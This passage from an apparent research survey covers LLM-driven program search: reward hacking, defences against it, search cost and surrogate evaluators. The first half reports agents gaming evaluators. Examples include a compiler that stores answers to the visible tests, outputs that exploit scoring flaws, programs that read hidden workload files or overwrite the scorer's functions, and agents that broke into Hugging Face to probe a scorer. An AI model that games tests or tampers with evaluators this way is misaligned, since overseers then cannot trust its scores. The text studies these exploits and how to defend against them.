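*SpecBench* extends the comparison to complete programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The visible tests check individual features, while the hidden tests combine those features in ways the specification already requires. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

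Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but large gaps remained. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points (28 according to the abstract) for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The 27-point figure implies an increase of about 50 points over the full range of sizes. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and gaps on the C compiler task alone ranged from 0 to 99 points.

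A gap this large needn't come from exploitation, as three programs show:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup-table compiler | 97% | 0% | Stored answers to the visible tests |
| An SQL database | 100% | 35% | Features worked alone but not together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | Accepted invalid programs |

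The database had separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows. A query that joined two tables and then grouped the result failed, because the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added. Zhao and colleagues say this isn't deliberate hacking, and they found through manual classification that deliberate exploits were rare.

Claude's C Compiler is even harder to describe as exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and nobody optimized it for *SpecBench*. It handled over 97 percent of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs, but it also compiled programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that assigned a string to a floating-point variable. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs. The failure looks more like an ordinary omission, though Zhao and colleagues present it as reward hacking in human-guided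 work.

Skalse's definition helps separate these cases because it compares a program before and after a change. When Codex replaced its real compiler with the table, the visible score rose by 44 points and the hidden score fell by 43. A database can develop a large gap between the two scores without such a replacement. If its visible score rises from 60 to 100 percent while its hidden score rises from 20 to 35, the gap grows from 40 to 65 points even though the program has improved on both measures.

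Stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and hidden tests. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gaps were smaller mainly because stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. That would happen if they were just better at building software, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that stronger models are less likely to exploit tests.

An experiment with more visible tests also suggests that both causes matter. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could apparently have done the missing work before, but the visible tests hadn't required it. But more tests don't help much when the agent can't write a program that passes them. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks.

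### Less exploitation in self-improved agents

A later Weco study, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found a decline. In the study, one AI agent rewrote the code of another. Each new version worked on a set of research tasks, guided by visible scores. The system adopted the version if its average hidden score was the best so far. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and adopted seven.

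The researchers then tested several versions of the agent on KernelBench, which they had not used in the selection. They counted a result as reward hacking if a kernel was more than 2 percent faster by itself but lost over half its speedup, or crashed, when used in training. The rate fell from 55 percent for the original agent to 39 percent for an intermediate version and 32 percent for the last one. An agent that people had developed over two years also had a rate of 39 percent.

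These percentages come from 38 pairs of a kernel and a model to train, so the decline from 55 to 32 percent is a drop from about 21 cases to 12. If the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 percent of the time. They probably aren't, since one kernel can appear with several models, which makes the evidence weaker than the 4 percent figure implies. The advantage over the human-developed agent is only three cases.

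Each agent in this study had only 20 steps, and the study compared different agents, not early and late steps of the same search. Its results therefore don't contradict the finding that longer searches lead to more exploitation. Its definition of reward hacking also differs, so its 55 percent isn't comparable with the earlier 73.8 percent.

Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes caused the decline. The final agent's prompts did include a reminder that hidden data would determine the score and that general solutions were better. The agent also repaired a scoring script that had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The repair was useful, but it means code under the agent's control could affect how an evaluation ran. With the same access, the agent might have made a less helpful change that raised the score.

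### A corrected signal-processing task

Exploits can also distort comparisons between search systems. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploitable flaw found while testing a coding agent that directs its own search. In one standard task, a program receives a noisy signal and must return a clean one. The score rewards smoothness and correlation with the true signal, which the program can't access.

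The evaluator didn't check the length of the output. A program that returned only two samples scored 0.9259, the highest score of any system. A straight line fits any two points, so two samples that move in the right direction correlate perfectly with the corresponding part of the signal. Two samples also can't contain the slope reversals that the evaluator penalizes.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues made the evaluator check the length and reran all the systems they had compared:

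| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.6420 | 0.7286 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.8171 | 0.7635 |
| EvoX | 0.7306 | 0.7288 |
| CORAL | 0.8229 | 0.7790 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |

AgentDiscover still came first, but its lead over CORAL shrank from 0.103 to 0.016. OpenEvolve's score rose by 0.087. The correction can't have caused this, because checking the length doesn't raise the score of a valid output, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. If results vary that much, a lead of 0.016 based on one run per system is weak evidence of which is better.

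The corrected evaluator also penalizes the true signal for not being smooth, because that signal contains oscillations of its own. The true signal scores only 0.727, and all five systems scored higher than that in the corrected comparison. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the scoring formula so that their results would remain comparable with earlier ones. A higher score may therefore still mean that a program has smoothed away part of the signal.

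### How well the defences work

The evidence is strongest for hidden tests. They exposed the lookup-table compiler at once, and in the self-improvement study they affected which changes survived. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible score, so a search that relied on that score might have adopted them. Hidden tests can still miss faults, and they lose their value if the search repeatedly uses their results or finds a way to read them.

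Both kinds of leak occurred in another *AgentDiscover* task, where a program assigns work to processors and the evaluator tests the assignment on the next recorded workload. The agent couldn't read the workload file from its workspace, but the programs it submitted could. Reading the file raised their score from 0.25 to 0.44. The researchers tried blocking suspicious words in the code, but this failed because a program can assemble a file name from harmless pieces.

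Other programs printed the workloads they received, and the evaluator returned the printed text to the agent as feedback. Later programs contained answers prepared for those workloads. In the strongest run, this raised the score to 0.201, compared with 0.153 for the best legitimate program. Farahbakhsh and colleagues blocked both exploits by running programs without access to the private data and no longer returning what they printed. The second change makes debugging harder because the agent no longer receives error messages.

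Isolation also keeps a submitted program from changing how its score is calculated. In the original signal-processing evaluator, the program ran in the same process as the scorer. One program replaced the correlation function with one that always returned a billion, and it received a score of 200 million. Running the program separately and passing only its output to the scorer prevents this. METR judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

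Isolation can't correct a bad scoring rule. The two-sample signal would have received the same score from a perfectly isolated evaluator. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found a similar flaw in a task of reordering a table's rows so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. A program that discarded the table and returned one long row many times scored 0.994, while the best valid ordering scored 0.737. The fix was to check that the output contained the original rows.

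Limits on plausible results can catch exploits that nobody anticipated. For kernels, hardware speed sets the limit. For the cleaned signal, scoring the true answer could have set the limit at 0.727, and any higher score would have been a reason to inspect the formula. Exploits that produce smaller gains can still stay within these limits.

Asking the agent to check itself has produced mixed results. In the first Weco study, the agent sometimes reviewed its own search for signs of reward hacking. With a 15 percent chance of a review after each step, the reward hacking rate on KernelBench fell from 78.5 to 61.5 percent. But chances of 10 and 20 percent brought no improvement, so the benefit at 15 percent looks partly like luck. Reviews after each new best score reduced the rate to 59.1 percent on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on ALE-Bench.

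A separate detector can be a program or another language model. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) use both in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*. Their program analyses the code to check whether the new kernel can run, in order to catch kernels that nothing calls. Zhao and colleagues cite two benchmarks of language models as detectors. On EvilGenie, the models detected exploits better than hidden tests did, but on TRACE, GPT-5.2 caught only 63 percent of exploits.

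Most teams also repair the evaluator whenever they find an exploit. Each repair fixes a known fault, but the search still selects for programs that exploit the remaining ones. The Stanford lab reports that new exploits kept appearing after repairs and were often harder to detect. It therefore recommends that people inspect high-scoring kernels even when they pass every automatic check. After a repair, the team also has to rescore the archive so that programs using old exploits don't remain as parents for new programs.

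## How many evaluations a search needs

Rescoring an archive of 5,000 programs after fixing the evaluator takes five seconds if each check takes a millisecond, and almost six years if each takes ten hours. Slow evaluators limit the search in the same way, so researchers try to improve the search's *sample efficiency*, meaning how few samples it needs to reach a given result.

Papers use "sample" to mean a call to a language model, a program that the evaluator scores, or an object that a program examines while it runs. These counts can differ greatly. Suppose a search makes 1,000 model calls and 100 return broken or duplicate code, leaving 900 programs for the evaluator to score. If each program tries 10,000 circle packings per second for 100 seconds, the search examines 900 million packings.

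Some comparisons count evaluations inconsistently. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), which is about improving the software around language-model agents, counts both model sessions and test runs for its own method but only test runs for the competing methods. Farahbakhsh and colleagues limited AgentDiscover to 100 submitted candidates on some tasks, but that limit doesn't cover the experiments the agent runs itself before it submits anything.

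### The cost of a search

For N candidates, a search costs

N × (cost of a proposal + cost of an evaluation)

in time or money. If a language model takes 30 seconds to write a program, the times in sequence are:

| Candidates | With a 1-millisecond check | With a 10-hour simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75 minutes | 62.5 days |
| 5,000 | 42 hours | 5.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 347 days | 1,100 years |

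With the fast check, generating proposals takes more than 99.99 percent of the time, so a faster evaluator would not noticeably speed up the search. With the simulation, generating proposals takes less than 0.1 percent of the time, so the search speeds up only if it runs fewer or faster simulations.

Running evaluations in parallel saves time. FunSearch typically used 15 processes to call the language model and 150 to run evaluations. But if 150 machines run all 150 simulations at once, no program can build on the result of another. AlphaEvolve took 15 mutations to develop its program for finding matrix multiplication schemes. If each mutation had to wait for a ten-hour evaluation of the previous one, the sequence would take more than six days, however many machines were available.

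Georgiev and colleagues tested between 2 and 20 parallel threads on one of the autocorrelation problems. Runs with 20 threads beat the best published bound much sooner but made more model calls in total. Twenty threads make roughly ten times as many calls per hour as two, so they use fewer calls in total only if they finish in less than about a tenth of the time. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared four agents with one on a scheduling task, with five runs of each. Four agents were faster, but their results for the same spending were not clearly different from those of one agent.

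### From a million samples to a hundred

For FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast language model over a slower, better one and drew about a million samples. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) reported beating AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles after only 150 evaluations. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, put the cost of those evaluations at about $12. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) used 2,100 model calls to develop an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in DNA, and contrasts this with two million programs for one FunSearch result.

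| System | Task | Reported samples | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (2023) | One admissible set, used to build large cap sets | 2,000,000 programs | $800–$1,400 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Typical problem | Thousands of model samples | Not given |
| ShinkaEvolve (2025) | 26 circles | 150 programs | About $12 |
| The Little Scientist (2026) | Patterns in DNA | 2,100 model calls | Not given |
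| AgentDiscover (2026) | 26 circles | At most 100 submissions | Not given |
| Sander's loop (2026) | 12 circle-packing sizes together | 14 proposals | $27.72 |

These numbers don't show a ten-thousandfold gain in efficiency, because the tasks differ and so does the work that each program does. FunSearch's programs built a set directly, while ShinkaEvolve's winning program ran a numerical optimizer and a randomized search of its own. Sander's starting program had beaten all ten records before the first model call.

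Even on the same 26-circle problem, the systems received different help. ShinkaEvolve's prompt gave the sum to beat, 2.635, and suggested placing circles at the corners and using the SLSQP optimizer, and the winning program did both. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with these hints, it reached its published result in all three runs, but with a minimal prompt it did so in only one of three. With so few runs, a split like this would occur by chance one time in five, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AlphaEvolve's budget for this problem is also unknown.

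Gideoni and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. One simple method drew independent programs from a language model and kept the best. It equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring high scores, and equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and it used some cheaper models while the simple methods used only the strongest one. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that complicated search rules explain most of the savings in evaluations.

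Restating the problem helped more than changing the search method. On an inequality from Fourier analysis, where lower is better, every method improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers gave the search a larger class of functions in a form that was easier to optimize, every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of 30 search strategies on three mathematical problems with four open models, using more than 3.1 million model calls. For each problem and model, every strategy got the same number of calls. No strategy was reliably the best, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler alternatives. Lange and colleagues had found that always editing the best program works well at first and then stalls. In the larger study, occasionally editing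 a program chosen from the whole search history helped in some cases and hurt in others. The largest model had 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

### Better proposals

A stronger model can reduce the number of evaluations a search needs. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on the autocorrelation problem, with 50 runs of a cheap one and 20 of an expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output, so it was cheaper overall, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

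The better choice of model also depends on the cost of evaluation. Suppose a search needs 500 calls at 30 cents each with the expensive model, or 1,000 calls at 1.5 cents each with the cheap one. If evaluation is almost free, the totals are about $150 and $15. If each evaluation costs $20, they are $10,150 and $20,015. The expensive model is cheaper overall once an evaluation costs more than 27 cents.

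Better feedback may have a similar effect. In AgentDiscover, an optional second agent reads the records of earlier sessions and writes advice for the next one. Farahbakhsh and colleagues copied partly finished searches 15 times and added this advice to each copy. With advice, the search beat its previous best within two candidates in 73 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent without it. But the advice came from Claude Opus 4.6 and the search ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so the benefit may come partly from the stronger model.

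More elaborate instructions can also waste tokens. Smith's system made a language model state a hypothesis, predict the result and explain any difference. In a preregistered test, seven of ten versions of this loop failed to beat repeated independent sampling from the same model. The full version did worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. In the best version, the model received only the problem, the required interface and the last attempt.

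ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-duplicates before evaluating them. It converts each program's code into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measures how similar the list is to those of earlier programs. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. In an ablation, which removes one component at a time, Lange and colleagues found that the similarity check improved results substantially, while the language model's judgment added little. Generating a rejected program still takes a model call, so the saving is largest when evaluation is slow.

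Training the model during the search puts each score to a second use, changing what the model proposes next. TTT-Discover does this with reinforcement learning on each problem. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared it on eight tasks with CORAL, an agent system, and AgentDiscover, neither of which trains its model. TTT-Discover used an open model with 120 billion parameters, while the other two used Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol. TTT-Discover beat CORAL on seven tasks, but AgentDiscover beat TTT-Discover on all eight. The results suggest that training can make up for a weaker model, but the comparison doesn't include TTT-Discover's costs and can't show whether training saves evaluations.

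### Evaluation cascades

An evaluation cascade runs a cheap test first and a more expensive one only if the candidate passes. The average cost per candidate is

cost of the cheap test + share that passes × cost of the expensive test

If a ten-minute test rejects 90 percent of candidates before a ten-hour simulation, the average evaluation time per candidate is 70 minutes, almost 90 percent less than simulating every candidate. The short test may also reject good candidates. If it loses a fifth of them, the search needs 25 percent more candidates to find the same number of good ones, which raises the effective average to about 88 minutes. Testing in stages is harmful when the first test favours the wrong candidates, such as training recipes that improve a model quickly at first but give poor final results.

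AlphaEvolve supports multi-stage cascades, and Smith's system tries each program on four or five cases before the full benchmark. Gupta and colleagues applied the idea to whole searches. They found that early scores predicted final ones well, so they started several strategies, stopped the weak runs and gave the remaining budget to the others. This did better than picking one strategy at random or dividing the budget equally.

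### Controlling the spending

Spending also becomes less productive as a search goes on. Sander spent $4.96 on the first five iterations after the starting program, which raised the total score by 0.57, and $22.76 on the next nine, which added 0.02. A rule that stops the search after four iterations with little progress would have halved the spending and lowered the final score by only 0.006. Sander checked the rule only against this run, and other searches may improve again after a longer pause.

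*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CostAda, a system that weighs progress against its cost. If a short prompt brings the same gain as one that costs six times as much, the group of programs that used the short prompt gets more credit. As the budget runs down, the system explores less and favours groups that have recently raised the overall best score. CostAda matched the strongest competitor's final result with at most half the budget in 13 of 16 combinations of benchmark and model.

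That budget covers language-model calls but not the time spent running the evaluator, which is most of the cost when the evaluator is slow. If a $20 simulation follows each call, the total is $20.01 with a 1-cent call and $20.06 with a 6-cent call, so there is little reason to prefer the cheaper one.

### Search mode

Georgiev and colleagues use the term *search mode* for runs in which AlphaEvolve's programs search for a construction instead of writing one down. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early on, and later ones make fine adjustments, so the final construction may come from several programs run in succession.

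Each evaluation takes longer in search mode by design, but each model call can lead to ten million checks. Checking one object may take only 10 microseconds, but if each program searches for 100 seconds, 5,000 programs need about 139 processor hours.

The method fails with a slow evaluator. In 100 seconds, a program could run a one-second simulation 100 times but couldn't finish a ten-hour simulation. A single program would need more than a year to try 1,000 objects with the ten-hour simulation.

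### How far fewer samples can make up for a slow evaluator

If each evaluation is a ten-hour simulation, cutting a search from a million evaluations to 150, a factor of about 6,700, shortens it from 1,100 years to two months, which is slow but possible. With a four-day battery test, 150 evaluations in sequence would still take 600 days. A ten-hour simulation takes 36 million times as long as a one-millisecond check, so running fewer evaluations makes up for only a small part of that difference.

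The figure of 150 also comes from circle packing, where each program could try many arrangements before the evaluator scored its best one. Another ShinkaEvolve experiment is a better guide to slow evaluation. It searched for a training formula for language models that send each piece of text to a few specialized subnetworks, with the aim of spreading the work more evenly among them. Each evaluation required training a model with 556 million parameters on two billion tokens, so Lange and colleagues ran only 30 iterations. The resulting formula adds one term to an established one, and they report that it also did better in a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Thirty evaluations can therefore be enough to improve a strong starting point, but this experiment doesn't show that they are enough to find a new method from scratch.

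If candidates are independent and the evaluator is exact, a search that tests 10,000 candidates has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one good one when about one in 3,300 is good. A search that tests 30 has the same chance only when about one in ten is good. A team that can run only 30 simulations therefore needs a generator that produces good candidates about 300 times as often, or a fast way to discard most candidates before simulating them, such as predicting the simulation's result.

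## Simulators and surrogates for expensive evaluations

A search can replace an expensive evaluation with a simulator, a smaller version of the real test, or a surrogate. A simulator is a program that calculates what would happen from known rules, such as the laws of physics. A smaller version is the real test on a reduced scale, such as a short training run. A surrogate is a formula or model that researchers fit to the results of past tests. Each goes wrong in its own way:

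| Substitute | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Replaying recorded requests on imaginary GPUs | It leaves out an effect that matters in the real system |
| Smaller version | Training a small model to choose a recipe for a large one | The best method at small scale isn't the best at full scale |
| Surrogate | Predicting a protein's brightness from its sequence | Predictions fail for candidates unlike those already tested |

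One evaluation can combine all three. To score a battery-charging program, Liu and colleagues use simplified physics to simulate 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures. They then use the early loss of capacity to predict how many cycles the battery would last.

### A 168-line simulator

Simulators are common in research on computer systems. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to use them in automated search: the code of a real system is often too long for a language model to read at once, and a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster.

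One of their 11 case studies concerns mixture-of-experts models, which ShinkaEvolve's training experiment also used. These models contain specialized subnetworks, called experts, spread across many GPUs. A GPU that holds too many popular experts slows down the others. When demand changes, an algorithm has to copy the busiest experts and rearrange all the experts across the GPUs. The balance of an arrangement is the average load per GPU divided by the load on the busiest GPU, so a perfect arrangement scores 1.

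Suppose eight experts have loads of 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. If an algorithm assigns the first four to GPUs 1 to 4 and then the last four in the same GPU order, the loads are 120, 100, 80 and 60. The balance, which is the mean load divided by the maximum, is 90/120, or 0.75. If the algorithm reverses the GPU order for the last four experts, every GPU has a load of 90 and the balance is 1.

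The starting program, DeepSeek's open-source algorithm, places experts one at a time and took about 540 milliseconds. An unpublished version from a frontier AI laboratory uses the alternating order to place them all at once and took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve found the same pattern in about five hours for less than $10 and cut the time to 3.7 milliseconds, with the same balance. Cheng and colleagues call this a fivefold speedup, although their summary table gives a factor of two.

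The simulator has only 168 lines because it models little more than the load on each GPU. The placement algorithm actually runs, so its running time is measured directly. The load balance it achieves is less certain, because the load records came from only two datasets, ShareGPT's chatbot conversations and GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

The team thinks the language models are highly unlikely to have seen the laboratory's unpublished code. But the models may have learned to alternate the order from another source, since it is an old way to divide things fairly and some sports leagues use it when teams pick players.

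### Where the searches failed

The search found no new method for online transaction scheduling. A transaction is a group of database reads and writes that must take effect together. Transactions that need the same record may have to wait for one another, so their order affects the total time. In the online version, the scheduler must choose an order quickly, without full information about what each transaction will read or write.

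OpenEvolve's best program was Shortest Makespan First, which was already the best published method. It samples a few waiting transactions and picks the one that adds least to the total time. Cheng and colleagues think the language model had probably seen the paper describing it in training. The simulator could measure how well the method performed, but not whether it was new.

In the offline version, where the scheduler knows every transaction in advance, the search found schedules 34 percent shorter than those of Shortest Makespan First, though the summary table lists 20 percent. The comparison favours the new program because Shortest Makespan First is designed for the harder online setting.

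The simulator also assumes that every operation takes one unit of time, so a chain of ten operations always takes ten units. If one of them had to fetch data from a disk and took 100 times as long as the others, the chain would take 109 units. A schedule that is shorter in the simulator could therefore take longer on a real database.

The team also tried to compress the weights of a language model. After 200 rounds, the result used about as many bits per weight as the reference method, but its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 14.2 percent worse.

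In the follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng and colleagues ran three search systems with two language models on ten tasks, three times for each combination. The table shows the best and worst of the six averages for six of the tasks:

| Task | Better score | Human reference | Best average | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on GPUs | Higher | 21.9 | 26.3 | 26.2 |
| Discounted cloud machines, several regions | Lower | 92.3 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
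| Discounted cloud machines, one region | Lower | 101.7 | 95.7 | 112.7 |
| Expert placement | Higher | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Moving data between clouds | Lower | 626 | 690 | 955 |
| Cooperation among AI agents | Higher | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.188 |

On five of the ten tasks, all six combinations beat the human reference on average. On two tasks (moving data between clouds and cooperation among agents), none did.

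The follow-up reports that ShinkaEvolve found an even faster expert-placement program, which takes 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for the laboratory's version. But ShinkaEvolve's average scores on this task, 0.118 and 0.120, are below the human reference. The 13-fold speedup may therefore come from one unusually good run, or the combined score may give little weight to speed.

### How much detail a simulator needs

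A simulator has to reproduce the behaviour that matters for the problem. Cheng and colleagues add that the right level of detail also depends on the kinds of solution the search might explore. A simulator detailed enough to compare human designs may therefore be too crude for a search.

Suppose a cloud simulator treats moving a job between machines as instant, when a real move takes three minutes. An engineer's program that moves the job twice a day would lose only six minutes a day on real machines. But a search might find a program that moves the job every ten minutes to get the lowest price, and that program would spend 30 percent of its time moving. The simulator for discounted cloud machines does include a delay for each move, so it penalizes such programs.

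More detailed simulations usually take more computing time. One task in the follow-up tests congestion control in the network simulator ns-3, where 100 rounds of search took about an hour, or about 36 seconds each. The large network simulation described earlier takes at least 11 hours per candidate. A program that does well in the small network may fail in the large one, where many more streams of traffic can collide.

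The team suggests writing a separate simulator for each problem, such as one that models processor scheduling but leaves out the rest of the operating system. A search could then adjust the simulator until its results match the real system's. However, the match would cover only the programs tested, and a later search could produce programs that behave differently.

They also suggest a cascade that starts with a simple cost formula, moves through increasingly detailed simulators, and ends with the real system. Testing on the real system matters most for a result that people intend to use, because a more detailed simulator can share a wrong assumption with a simpler one.

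### Smaller versions of the real test

A smaller test can take much less computation. Physicists simulate light in a device by dividing space into a grid and time into short steps. Doubling the spacing of a three-dimensional grid leaves an eighth as many cells and allows time steps twice as long, so the simulation needs about a sixteenth of the computation. A ten-hour run would take less than 40 minutes. But the coarse grid can't represent details smaller than one of its cells, so it is least reliable for designs that depend on fine structure.

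With training recipes, the danger is that the ranking changes with scale. Suppose two recipes give these prediction errors after C units of computing:

Recipe A: 2.2 + 1/√C

Recipe B: 2.0 + 1.5/√C

| Computing | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| 4 units | 2.70 | 2.75 |
| 100 units | 2.30 | 2.15 |

Recipe A is better than recipe B in runs shorter than 6.25 units, but B is better in longer ones. A search that uses only one-unit runs would discard B. Adding a four-unit run would show the gap shrinking from 0.30 to 0.05, which is a good reason to test both recipes at a larger size.

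ShinkaEvolve's experiment with training formulas is encouraging but limited evidence that small runs can guide a search. It shows only that one winning formula kept its advantage in a model about five times as large. Researchers would also have to train models of the larger size with the rejected formulas to find out whether small runs rank methods the same way large runs do.

Even if small runs rank methods well overall, they may not help much near the end of a search. Suppose the candidates' true quality and the independent error added by a small run are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.48. The small run's scores then have a correlation of about 0.9 with true quality and order 86 percent of random pairs correctly.

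Later in the search, the remaining candidates are all good, and their true quality varies by only 0.1. The same test now orders only about 56 percent of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Simulators and surrogates have the same problem, so a high correlation over a wide range of candidates is weak evidence that a fast test can choose well among the best ones.

### How a surrogate chooses the next test

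Suppose a team wants to find the best charging current for a battery, and each real test takes four days. A surrogate-guided search could work like this:

1. The team runs a few real tests. Currents of 1, 2 and 3 units get scores of 4, 7 and 9.
2. It fits a surrogate to the results. The quadratic curve through these three points is 4.5x − 0.5x², where x is the current.
3. A computer calculates the predicted score for thousands of untested currents, which takes almost no time. The curve peaks at 4.5 units, with a predicted score of about 10.1.
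4. The team runs a real test at 4.5 units.
5. It adds the result to the data, fits the surrogate again and returns to step 3.

If the battery overheats above 4 units, the real score at 4.5 might be 2. The team could not have learned this from the first three tests, because none of them used a current near that level. The failed test takes four days, but its result corrects the curve. If the team had trusted the prediction without testing it, it would have chosen a current that ruins the battery.

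Choosing the highest prediction every time can also keep the search in one small area. Many methods therefore estimate how uncertain each prediction is and choose the candidate with the highest value of

predicted score + k × uncertainty

where k controls how much the search explores. Suppose one candidate has a prediction of 9.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and another has 9.0 with an uncertainty of 1.0. With k = 0, the search tests the first. With k = 1, the values are 9.7 and 10.0, so it tests the second, which could turn out much better and will teach the surrogate more.

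### Why search finds the surrogate's errors

A surrogate's highest predictions tend to be too high because picking the top scores favors candidates it overestimates, just as picking the fastest of many timings favors lucky runs. Rerunning the surrogate can't reveal the error, since it gives the same prediction again. The problem gets worse as the search moves away from the tested candidates, where the surrogate's errors are usually larger.

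Suppose a search considers 1,000 candidates similar to the tested ones and 1,000 that are very different. In both groups, true scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the similar candidates and 2 for the different ones. With normal distributions, the winners would on average be:

| Group | Highest prediction | True score of that candidate |
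|---|---|---|
| Similar to tested candidates | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Very different | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The search would choose the candidate with a prediction of 7.2, although the other one is more than twice as good. A surrogate that correctly estimated its own errors would avoid this by moving uncertain predictions toward the average. Those errors are difficult to estimate without nearby test results.

Liu and colleagues show the effect with green fluorescent protein, which was first found in jellyfish. They trained a surrogate on existing laboratory measurements of variants close to the natural sequence, then used it to guide a search. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. They never updated the surrogate during this search, so the example shows only the danger of relying on a fixed surrogate.

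### Janus

Janus, which Liu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, updates its surrogates throughout the search. A language model writes both the candidate programs and the surrogates, which are also short programs. For a battery, a surrogate might contain a formula for heating and a rule that sharply lowers the score above a certain temperature. Janus adjusts the numbers in the formula to fit the real results so far.

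The language model's general knowledge can make up for a shortage of data. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues predicted when a network's data losses would jump as more computers sent to the same receiver. Losses stay low until the network's capacity runs out, then rise suddenly. Each surrogate learned from only 12 simulations. On eight new network settings, the language model's surrogate missed the point of the jump by an average of 0.5 steps on the scale of sender numbers tested, compared with 2.1 steps for the best conventional surrogate.

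Janus scores a surrogate mainly by whether its top few predictions include the best programs tested so far. Accuracy on poor programs matters much less, because those programs won't get a real test. Scoring surrogates by how well they ranked all programs instead reduced the final improvement on an optical design task from 656 to 405 percent.

Different surrogates may work best for different kinds of program, so Janus groups similar programs and keeps a credit score for each surrogate in each group:

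credit = (1 − a) × score on past results + a × record on recent recommendations

Here a = n/(n + κ), where n is the number of the surrogate's recommendations that have had a real test, and κ is a constant. Suppose κ is 5 and a surrogate scores 0.8 on past results but only 0.2 on its five latest recommendations. Then a is one half, and the credit falls to 0.5, so the surrogate has less influence on what Janus tests next in that group.

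Janus sends the waiting program with the highest priority to the real test:

priority = w₁ × p × s + w₂ × p × u + w₃ × d

The surrogates supply the predicted chance p that the program is valid, its predicted score s, and the uncertainty u. The last term, d, measures how much the program differs from earlier ones, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance between the three aims.

A program can become a parent or the new record only after a real test, whatever its predicted score. This keeps programs that a surrogate wrongly accepts out of the archive, though each one still wastes a test. Wrong rejections are harder to notice because the rejected program never gets a real test, whose result could correct the surrogate. Janus therefore sends some programs to the real test without consulting the surrogates.

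### What Janus saved

The researchers compared Janus with a similar search that had no surrogates, running each three times on five tasks. They set the target at 99 percent of the improvement that the simpler search had achieved by the end, then counted the real evaluations each needed to reach it:

| Task | Without surrogates | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
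| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction is 59.1 percent. If each battery evaluation were a four-day test on a real cell and the tests ran one at a time, Janus would need 128 days instead of 328.

The two largest reductions are the least convincing evidence that learning from past results helps. Janus reached the reactor target after three evaluations and the restocking target after five, when its surrogates had almost no results to learn from. The language model's prior knowledge or a few lucky early programs may explain most of those gains. The average reduction on the other three tasks is 44 percent.

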